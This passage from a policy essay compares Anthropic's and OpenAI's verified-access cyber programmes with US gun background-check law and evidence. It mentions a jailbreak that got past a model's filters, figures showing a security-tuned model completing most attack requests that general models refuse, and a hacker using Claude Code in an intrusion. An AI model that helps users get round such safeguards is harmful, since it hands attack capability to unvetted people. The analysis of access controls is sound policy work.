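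Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. The government's later request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 fits that explanation, although Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. The speed of the settlement is also some evidence against a vendetta.

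The courts have split over the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the label was "unlawful retaliation". In September a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the company's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither the rulings nor the other public evidence establishes why Lutnick acted in June. This uncertainty is a drawback of using private letters, since an official applying published criteria could have pointed to the one that Fable failed.

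### Did a nationality bar address the risk?

Barring foreigners was a poor way to keep the models from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and agents willing to evade that ban could also use an American front company, a stolen account or a recruit with a US passport. The order shut out British hospitals and Canadian lawyers, who posed no obvious threat, but did nothing to stop American criminals from using the same jailbreak.

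If Anthropic's tests were right, the order could not even have kept Beijing from getting the specific abilities described in Amazon's report, since a Chinese model already had them. Barring foreign nationals made more sense as protection against whatever else the jailbreak might unlock. But the jailbreak relied on a weakness in the filters that users of any nationality could have exploited.

The order kept attackers away from Fable for 18 days, but only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone. Had the company been able to sort its customers by nationality that evening, an American with the jailbreak could have kept using it. If officials believed the danger was serious, they would have done better to order a short suspension for all users, or to limit access to customers Anthropic had already vetted.

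The government itself moved towards the second option. The annex of 26 June admitted foreign employees of approved organisations but still excluded American citizens who worked elsewhere. Unlike gun law, which lists barred buyers, the annex listed the customers Anthropic could serve and excluded everyone else. An approved list is much easier to enforce when nobody has compiled a reliable list of dangerous people, and it is tolerable for a specialised security tool with a hundred or so users. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, people would need official approval to use everyday software.

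## Verified access to cyber capabilities at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic chose Mythos users itself for more than two months before Lutnick approved a list of them. In April 2026 it announced the first model in the family, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave about 50 organisations access under Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), and they used the model to search their own code for flaws that attackers could exploit.

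On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the company would not name the new partners.

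Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The count comes from a survey of only some partners, so the true number is probably higher. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws, which is a good reason to limit access. But organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos to look for their own flaws. Tolomia reported that big American banks passed what they learned to community and regional banks without access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

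### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 it combined the two schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it offers to everyone block most security work to limit what attackers can do with them. Ordinary users can still ask Claude to review code or patch a known problem.

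The revised programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and each higher tier permits riskier work. The table shows the requirements in early December, taken from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
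| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Proof of identity | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | Same as for organisations in Defense Access | Same as for organisations in Defense Access |
| Proof of work | A description | Evidence such as accreditations, certificates or test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
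| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

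The security controls matter because anyone who takes over a member's account gets that member's privileges. From 15 December, Defense Access members must also use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys. Organisations sign an attestation that they have the controls, and Anthropic's software enforces some, such as the rule on keys. For the rest, Anthropic relies largely on the attestation, as gun dealers relied on buyers' signed statements before background checks.

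### What a red team has to prove

A red team is a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. If a bank's own red team applies, the bank has to prove that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate from an outside auditor. It names the team's leader, gives the team's approximate size and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

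A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without these can qualify if they have at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, and evidence of recent work for a client.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. That caution seems wise. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes a hacker who raided South Korean financial firms in September. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker asked an AI assistant to write a security researcher's CV listing the results of the raids.

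In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide listed grounds for refusing even applicants with good credentials, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since these firms may pass the capabilities on.

### Records, removal and outside customers

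Members normally have to let Anthropic retain data on their use so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are already exempt and can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join yet because Bedrock does not support human review of automated safety warnings.

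Some work stays off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". ATF, by contrast, must offer a gun dealer a hearing before it revokes a licence. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

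Approval at first covers only internal use, which means work on the member's own systems and independent research into flaws. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work.
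- Anthropic does not yet accept any other product, such as one that lets clients prompt the model.

Without these limits, one verified firm could offer unfiltered access to customers whom Anthropic had never checked. Gun law has a similar problem when an eligible buyer passes a gun to somebody else. The dealer cannot watch what happens after the sale, but Anthropic can monitor the firm's account and can remove the firm for serving clients without approval.

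### OpenAI's version

OpenAI started with a general identity check. In April 2025 it began asking organisations that wanted its advanced models for a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. The company may also compare a business's details with official registration or tax records.

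OpenAI added a separate programme for security work in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request looks the same whether the person wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

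Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security testing. By the end of November, only organisations could apply for Daybreak Red.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests of how often OpenAI's models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. In one example, the other models refused a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies, but GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to it.

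Joining Blue made almost no difference for requests like these, because the general model still refused them after OpenAI removed the outer filters. In Red, the model refuses so rarely that safety depends mainly on how well OpenAI chooses and monitors its customers. OpenAI has since effectively added a third tier by requiring Red members to get separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

The two companies treat individuals differently. A researcher working alone can use Anthropic's lowest tier to get Mythos with some restrictions lifted. OpenAI gives the same researcher fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, and requires a physical security key to log in. OpenAI also bars members from using Daybreak for outside customers and refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

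OpenAI's contract puts more of the risk on business customers. Under its published terms, a customer guarantees that its application is true and must report any important change. If the customer breaks the programme's rules and somebody sues OpenAI over the result, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. A gun buyer who lies on the federal sale form commits a crime, but an applicant who lies to OpenAI breaches a contract, which may not deter a criminal using a front company.

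### Identity checks on ordinary users

Anthropic also checks the identity of some Claude users who have never applied for a security programme. It began asking them for photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An update to its privacy policy that took effect on 8 July formalised the checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts.

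Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine check, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

These checks could make it harder for a banned user to return with a new email address, though false accounts remain a problem. They would not have let Anthropic sort its customers by nationality in June, because only some users had completed them and Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which in most American states do not show citizenship.

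### Watching the customer after the sale

If a security tester passed every check in January and started using an AI company's model to attack hospitals in April, the company could notice the requests, refuse them and close the account. A dealer who sold someone a rifle in January would probably know nothing about attacks the buyer carried out with it in April, and could not take the rifle back.

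A company that controls access can also revoke it after a verification error, whereas ATF has to retrieve the gun if the FBI discovers that a buyer was barred after the buyer has received it. When OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked some users to verify again.

This continuing oversight is the biggest advantage of API access over a gun sale, but it has limits. Although a company sees what a customer asks, it may not know whether the customer has permission to attack the system in question. It has less to review if the customer is exempt from data retention. Closing the account also does not delete attack code that the model wrote and the customer saved elsewhere. The company has no more control over that code than a dealer has over a gun after selling it.

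Companies can also miss misuse of their models. The hacker in the South Korean case used Anthropic's Claude Code and a free Chinese hacking tool to take data on roughly 68,000 people. CrowdStrike traced the attack through files the hacker had left open on the internet, so Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better. That is a fair point about this hacker, but a more careful one would not have left them there. Verified identities would be most useful when the company's own logs are the main evidence.

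### Asking for a reason

A gun buyer does not have to explain why they want a gun, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect applicants for reduced safeguards to show that they do legitimate security work.

New York similarly used to require people who wanted to carry a handgun in public to show a special need for self-defence. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2022. The ruling was based on the right to bear arms, so it does not limit a private company's choice of customers.

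Asking applicants for a reason suits security work fairly well. Security professionals earn certificates, accreditations and public credit for the flaws they find, while a background check would miss the many capable attackers who have no criminal record. But this approach puts the burden on honest applicants, and it would be far too restrictive for a general-purpose model. Both companies reduce the burden by letting people they refuse keep using their ordinary models, much as a gun shop might refuse to sell someone a machine gun but still sell them a hunting rifle.

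### Privacy

Identity checks create records that thieves would like to steal, and users cannot change their faces after a breach as they would a password. Persona Identities, an outside contractor, collects and holds Claude users' ID images and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models, although its staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Using a contractor keeps the images separate from users' conversations, but a breach at Persona could still expose the images.

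Security professionals' work records may be more sensitive than their passports, because their requests can describe unfixed flaws that a thief could use to break into the affected systems. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Storing the data in the customer's own cloud would spread the risk, provided Anthropic can still inspect the data when it suspects misuse.

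A gun dealer sees only the result of a background check. Similarly, an AI company could keep only a customer's verified name and the outcome of the identity check, and have the images used in the check deleted once the period for appeals ends. The company would still need to keep usage logs long enough to investigate an attack, so a law should set separate time limits for keeping identity records and usage logs.

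### Small firms and foreign researchers

People without credentials or a large employer can struggle to get the best tools. A talented researcher working alone cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and a testing firm that opened six months ago can apply only if it already has a recognised accreditation or credit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. If so, a firm that gets approval early may win clients from equally good firms that are still waiting.

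Researchers abroad face further obstacles, because OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates. Some foreign institutions, however, have had access to Mythos, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited by SiliconANGLE. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI began vetting members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. An independent researcher in a country outside these alliances lacks such connections, even if they maintain software used worldwide.

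The companies have tried to help those who miss out. Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular security scans for open-source projects in October, and announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Under OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can ask for subsidised access. Scans may be the better remedy for an overworked volunteer, who gets a list of flaws without learning a new tool. They are much less help to a researcher whose job is to investigate other people's software. Individual membership of the lower tiers helps such a researcher more, and Anthropic's target of two days is a short wait if the company can meet it.

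### Appeals

Applicants who dispute a decision mostly have to appeal to the company that made it. Anthropic has a form for people who fail identity verification and another for people whose accounts it has banned. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer described being rejected after the process had apparently succeeded, with no way to retry.

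Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed explanations would help impostors improve their next application. A mistaken refusal also usually does less harm than in gun law, because the applicant can still use an ordinary model. But a refused firm may lose contracts, and some refusals will be mistaken, as some are in gun checks. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential evidence without showing it to the applicant.

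### Rules written by the seller

In April OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and did not think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires considerable judgement. Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence are more specific, but providing that evidence does not guarantee approval.

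Both companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and decides which other security firms may build products on its least restricted models. If it refused a competitor for good safety reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell those reasons from commercial ones. In the top tier, the US government takes part in the review, so a refused organisation may not know whether the company or the government objected.

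The case for leaving the rules to developers is that they know their models best and can act quickly. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for constrained products, but by early December it was accepting them for defensive work. Congress could not amend a statute that fast, but it could let companies choose the technical evidence while requiring them to publish their criteria, explain refusals where it is safe, and accept the decision of an outside appeals body. It could also require annual figures on refusals and successful appeals, like those the FBI publishes for guns.

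## How guns reach barred buyers, and whether checks reduce violence

The FBI counts the gun sales that background checks stop, but a barred buyer whom a dealer turns away can still look for a gun elsewhere. There are four main ways around the check:

- In a private sale, somebody who is not in the business of dealing sells a gun to another resident of the same state. Federal law requires no licence, check or record, although some states do.
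- In a straw purchase, an eligible person passes the check and buys the gun for someone else.
- A corrupt dealer skips the check or falsifies the records.
- A thief takes a gun from a home, a car or a shop.

Many guns travel by more than one of these routes. A burglar may sell a stolen pistol to a friend, and a straw buyer may supply a street dealer, so the person who commits a crime with the gun often does not know where it came from. Some people also make guns at home, with no seller.

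Shop staff sometimes help thieves. Since 27 November 2026, dealers, makers and importers have been able to run FBI background checks on employees and contractors who handle guns (Parsons, 2026, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*). Because the checks are optional, owners involved in the thefts will not use them, though honest owners who worry about their staff may well do so.

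### The line between a dealer and a private seller

The words "engaged in the business" separate dealers from private sellers. Congress used the phrase in 1968 without defining it, and in 1979 ATF asked the public for suggestions. It received 844 comments, with proposed thresholds from more than one gun a year to more than 100, but adopted none of them. ATF (2024) later explained that people could have avoided a licence by selling just under the limit, and would then have kept no records for police to use in tracing guns.

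A law requiring AI resellers to check their customers would need a similar line. A numerical threshold would be easy to apply, but a reseller could split its sales among several companies to stay below it.

In 1986 Congress defined a dealer as someone who regularly buys and resells guns "with the principal objective of livelihood and profit". The definition excluded people who make occasional sales for a hobby or sell off a personal collection. The committee behind the bill said that part-time businesses would still need a licence, but the word "livelihood" made it arguable whether people who had another job and resold guns for extra money needed one.

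The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 removed the word "livelihood". Anyone who repeatedly buys and sells guns "to predominantly earn a profit" now needs a licence, even if the profit is small. Two Republican senators who supported the change cited the 2019 shootings in Midland and Odessa, Texas. The gunman was barred from having a gun and had bought one from an unlicensed dealer.

There is still no fixed number of sales at which a seller needs a licence. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) gives examples. Someone who buys ten of the same handgun to resell at a profit, and starts selling them at a flea market three days later, needs a licence, while someone who sells 50 guns from a personal collection may not. Two sales can be enough if the seller is plainly starting a business. Courts also consider the prices, the places and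 conditions of the sales, and how the seller behaved.

Unlicensed dealing carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, but prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. The definition of dealing is so loose that a seller in a borderline case can often plausibly claim not to have known.

### The 2024 rule and the proposal to repeal it

In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to clarify who counts as a gun dealer with a list of presumptions. Officials would presume that people were dealing if, for example, they repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them, or within a year if the guns were like new and in their original packaging. Setting up a business account to take card payments for guns would count as evidence of a profit motive. A seller could rebut a presumption by showing, say, that the guns came from a personal collection. The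 presumptions applied to licensing and civil cases but not to criminal trials.

Fortune (2024) reported that President Biden said the rule would keep guns from "domestic abusers and felons", and that he asked Congress to require checks on all sales. The rule did not cover genuine private sales, so people could still sell inherited guns or part of a collection without a licence. But guns acquired mainly for self-defence did not count as part of a collection, so an owner selling several of those had less protection.

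In *Butler v. Bondi* (2025), two men and the National Rifle Association (NRA) challenged the ATF rule in an Alabama federal court, saying that fear of prosecution had stopped the men from trading guns with acquaintances and people they met at gun shows. The court ruled that ATF had exceeded its powers. A Texas judge had already blocked the rule for four states and several other plaintiffs, partly because it required gun owners to prove their innocence.

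Under President Trump, ATF largely agreed with the critics. In May 2026 it proposed to repeal the presumptions and the narrow definition of a collection, and received 2,231 comments. It argued that the rule had also failed in practice. Its field offices knew of no civil case in which officials had cited the presumptions, and the number of ordinary dealer licences had continued to fall.

| Fiscal year | Licensed dealers | New dealer applications |
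|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52,993 | 7,445 |
| 2022 | 52,173 | 5,619 |
| 2023 | 50,314 | 4,544 |
| 2024 | 47,776 | 4,350 |
| 2025 | 46,072 | 4,160 |

These figures are weak evidence that the rule failed. Applications were already falling steeply before it took effect in May 2024, by about a quarter in fiscal 2022 and a fifth in 2023. They fell by only about 4 percent in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. The rule might have slowed the decline, or the slump after the pandemic boom in gun sales might have been ending. Court orders also kept ATF from enforcing the rule in part of the country.

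On 12 June 2026, before ATF had finished, the Texas judge struck down the whole rule for everyone in *Texas v. ATF* (2026). ATF asked the judge to keep some sections, but the judge refused on 13 August, according to *Biden-Era "Engaged in the Business" Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026), an account by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA. ATF then appealed.

*Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026) quotes ATF's director, Robert Cekada, defending the appeal. Cekada said the government should have to prove that someone is dealing unlawfully, but wanted to keep some practical provisions, such as guidance for auctioneers and for dealers who are closing down. The guidance on closing matters because, without clear limits, a dealer who loses a licence can move the shop's stock into a "personal collection" and try to sell it without background checks.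 In October ATF was still considering the public comments before writing its final rule.

ATF says repeal should not affect trafficking prosecutions, because Congress banned unlicensed dealing by statute. That is probably right, given how little officials used the presumptions. But the rule may have changed what sellers did. NRA-ILA says it made law-abiding owners afraid to sell privately at all. If so, it probably also pushed some sales through licensed dealers, as its supporters wanted.

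A more serious challenge concerns the licence itself. On 19 November, in *United States v. Deare* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled on the appeal of a man sentenced to 97 months for conspiring to deal without a licence and for false statements about dealers' records. It held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales as well as possession, and sent the case back to the trial court. It did not strike down the licence requirement, and the government may still be able to show that licensing fits the country's historical tradition. If the government fails, the federal background check will also be at risk, because only licensees have to run one.

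### Straw purchases

The person at a gun dealer's counter must state on Form 4473 whether they are the actual buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court decided whether a false answer is a crime when both that person and the actual buyer could lawfully own the gun. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle in Pennsylvania because he expected a police discount. The uncle sent him a $400 cheque. Abramski bought the gun, stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, and later transferred it through a Pennsylvania dealer, where the uncle passed a background check.

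The Court upheld Abramski's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Kagan reasoned that the dealer must identify and check the person who is really acquiring the gun, because otherwise anyone could avoid the check by sending a friend. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the statute concerns the person to whom the dealer sells, and that both men were eligible. ATF had taken a view like Scalia's until 1995. Buying a gun as a genuine gift remains legal, because the giver is the real buyer.

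Before the 2022 Act, no federal law specifically banned straw purchases, so prosecutors had to charge straw buyers with lying on the form. The Act made it an offence to buy a gun for another person while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is barred, plans to use it in a serious crime, or will pass it to someone who is barred. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knows or has reason to believe that the gun will be used in certain crimes. Abramski would not have committed the new offence, since his uncle was eligible, but he could still have been convicted of lying.

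Longer prison sentences help only if someone catches the straw buyer. Straw buyers usually have clean records, so the background check finds nothing. The dealer might notice a companion who chooses the gun and supplies the cash, but otherwise police learn of the purchase only after they recover the gun and trace it.

### Where prisoners got their guns

The best national evidence on how criminals get guns comes from interviews in 2016 with 24,848 people in 364 state and federal prisons. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) used the answers to estimate that about 287,000 prisoners had a gun with them during the crime for which they were serving time. The table gives the sources named by those who answered the question about where they got the gun. Some named more than one.

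| Source | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
| Gift, or someone bought it for them | 10.8% |
| Bought or traded from family or a friend | 8.0% |
| Rented or borrowed from family or a friend | 6.5% |
| Gun shop or pawn shop | 9.1% |
| Gun show | 0.8% |
| Flea market | 0.4% |
| Theft, other than from the victim | 6.4% |
| Other, including guns found at the scene | 17.4% |

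Only 8.2 percent had bought or traded for the gun from a licensed dealer at a shop, market or show, and most of those said the dealer ran a background check. Gun shows supplied very few guns, despite their prominence in the debate about private sales. Many more came from friends and relatives. The 10.8 percent includes both straw purchases and presents, which the survey does not separate.

Shops were a more important source of guns for killers than for robbers. Among prisoners serving time for homicide, 43.5 percent had a gun and 5.9 percent had one from a retail source, or roughly one in seven of those who were armed. Among armed robbers, the figure was about one in 24. Some of the killers could presumably have passed a check because they had no previous record.

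Keane (2019), writing for the gun industry's trade association in *Inmate Survey*, concludes that criminals rarely get guns from retailers and notes that the share who do had fallen by 10 percentage points over time. The first claim is a fair summary of the survey. Checks at shops may still be useful, because people who expect to fail one have a reason to get guns elsewhere. The decline is consistent with checks working, though the survey cannot show what caused it.

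Most guns sold illegally were first sold legally by a dealer, but a prisoner who bought one on the street may know only the last seller, so the survey doesn't show how the gun got there. Some prisoners may also have lied to protect a friend. About 10 percent of state prisoners who had been armed, and 14 percent of federal ones, gave no usable answer about where they got the gun. The survey also excluded anyone under 18 and anyone the police never caught.

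### What gun traces add

Traces cover the other end of the chain, the dealer's first sale. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) found that about 1.2 percent of active dealers, or 1,020 shops, accounted for 57 percent of the guns traced to active dealers in 1998. About 86 percent of dealers had no traces that year. This concentration was why ATF sent letters demanding extra reports from dealers linked to many crime guns.

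A small number of shops would account for many traces even if every dealer were honest, because some shops sell far more guns than others and some are near high-crime cities. A shop can also sell lawfully to straw buyers it has no reason to suspect. Trace counts are a good way to choose which dealers to inspect, but a high count does not prove that a dealer broke the law.

Trafficking investigations give a better idea of who moves guns illegally. In *Following the Gun* (2000), ATF examined 1,530 of them and found straw buyers in almost half. Corrupt licensed dealers appeared in fewer than one in ten, but those cases involved nearly half of all the guns.

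The pattern had changed by the time ATF published the third volume of its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* in 2024. It covers more than 9,700 investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021. Unlicensed dealing and straw purchases each appeared in about two-fifths of them. Unlicensed dealers accounted for more than 68,000 guns, about 54 percent of those that investigators linked to trafficking. The definition of "engaged in the business" therefore matters for a large part of the illegal trade, even though the 2024 rule had little effect on prosecutions. These figures describe only cases that ATF chose to pursue, so they understate routes that are hard to detect.

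Trace data cannot fill that gap, because a trace normally stops at the first buyer and does not show whether the gun then moved through a private sale, a theft or a straw purchase. A short time between sale and recovery suggests trafficking, but a theft soon after the sale can also explain it. Not every traced gun was used in a violent crime.

### Did the Brady Act save lives?

The Brady Act of 1993 gave researchers a natural comparison, because some states already had similar checks. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared death rates from 1985 to 1997 in 32 states that had to introduce checks with rates in the other states. If the checks prevented murders, homicide should have fallen further in those 32 states after 1994.

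Ludwig and Cook found that the Brady Act had no detectable effect on adult homicide or on suicide overall. Gun suicides among people aged 55 and over did fall by about 6 percent relative to comparison states. The fall was larger where the Act introduced a waiting period as well as a check. This suggests that the delay may have prevented more suicides than the records search, since people in a suicidal crisis usually have no conviction for a check to find.

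The study is strong evidence against a large effect from checking only dealers' customers, but it cannot rule out a modest one. Homicide was falling quickly across the country in the 1990s for other reasons. Traffickers had also been buying guns in states with weak laws to sell in states with strict ones. If Brady checks reduced that supply, killings could have fallen in both groups, and the comparison would not have shown the effect. The Act also did not cover private sales, so a barred buyer could avoid the new check by finding an unlicensed seller.

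### Extending checks to private sales

California closed that gap in 1991 by requiring almost all private sales to go through licensed dealers, who run the check. At the same time, it barred people with convictions for violent misdemeanours from having guns for ten years. If private sales were the main reason for Brady's disappointing results, California should have had better results.

*California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2018) compares the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mixture of other states chosen so that its death rates before 1991 closely match the real state's. The mixture's later death rates estimate what would have happened in California without the new laws.

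Over the next ten years the two policies together made no measurable difference to gun homicide. Gun suicide fell below the rate in synthetic California, but suicide by other methods fell by a similar amount, so the gun laws were probably not the cause. A related study of Indiana and Tennessee, which repealed their broader checks in 1998, found no clear increase in gun deaths afterwards.

One likely explanation is that many private sellers ignored the law, so it stopped few sales to barred buyers. A licensed dealer who skips a check can lose the business, but two acquaintances who trade privately run little risk if neither tells the police. *Comprehensive background check policy and background checks in three US states* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2018) tested whether new laws led to more checks. The number rose by 22 to 34 percent in Delaware, depending on the type of gun, but did not rise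 overall in Colorado or Washington.

Weak compliance is only a partial defense of the policy, because a legislature has to judge a law by how well people will actually comply with it, and better enforcement would require police to investigate sales that leave no record. Incomplete criminal records would also have let some barred Californians pass background checks in the 1990s, a problem that should be smaller today.

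### Permits obtained before the sale

Some states require a permit to buy a handgun, even from a private seller. Connecticut introduced this requirement in 1995. Buyers had to apply to the local police, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. The state also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21.

*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph and colleagues, 2015) used the synthetic control method to estimate that gun homicides were 40 percent lower over the law's first ten years than they would have been without it. Homicides by other means did not fall similarly, which makes it less likely that a general decline in violence explains the result. But the synthetic Connecticut used for comparison consisted mostly of Rhode Island, where a small number of killings can change the homicide rate considerably.

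Missouri did the reverse in 2007, abolishing a permit requirement it had kept for more than 80 years. In *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides*, Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) compared the state with the rest of the country and estimated that the repeal raised its gun homicide rate by about 23 percent. Again, homicides without guns did not follow the same pattern. Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007. The researchers adjusted for this, but it is hard to separate the effects of two changes made in the same state at the same time.

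McCourt and colleagues (2020) re-examined both states with data to 2017 and estimated a 28 percent reduction in gun homicide in Connecticut and a 47 percent increase in Missouri. Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended checks at the point of sale without requiring permits, showed no comparable benefit. The direction of the results is consistent, but their size is uncertain. Missouri's later figures include the years after the unrest in Ferguson in 2014, when killings in St Louis rose sharply. Several researchers worked on all three studies, so the 2020 paper is not a fully independent test.

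A permit might work better than a check at the counter for several reasons. A straw buyer has to deal with the police in advance, perhaps give fingerprints, and take a course, all for a small payment. Officials have time to find missing records. A private seller can ask to see the permit without arranging a check through a dealer, and has no excuse for selling to somebody without one. The cyber programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this model than to a gun shop's check, because each company verifies applicants before giving them the riskier capabilities and can take days over a difficult case.

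### How each side reads the results

The research organisation RAND reviews this literature in *The Science of Gun Policy*. It has rated the evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicide as moderate, and the evidence on extending checks to private sales as inconclusive. Its rating of dealer checks is more favourable than Ludwig and Cook's study alone would suggest, because RAND also considers other comparisons between states. RAND is more cautious about permits than the Connecticut and Missouri researchers are, which is understandable because the evidence depends so heavily on those two states.

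Supporters of gun rights usually start from the prisoner survey. They argue that if criminals mostly get guns on the street, more paperwork for lawful buyers will not stop them, and that California shows even a law covering private sales makes little difference. They also object that a permit lets the government delay the exercise of a constitutional right. The argument about street guns explains the California result well, but it explains the results in Connecticut and Missouri less well, because a similar supply of street guns there should have made permits irrelevant too.

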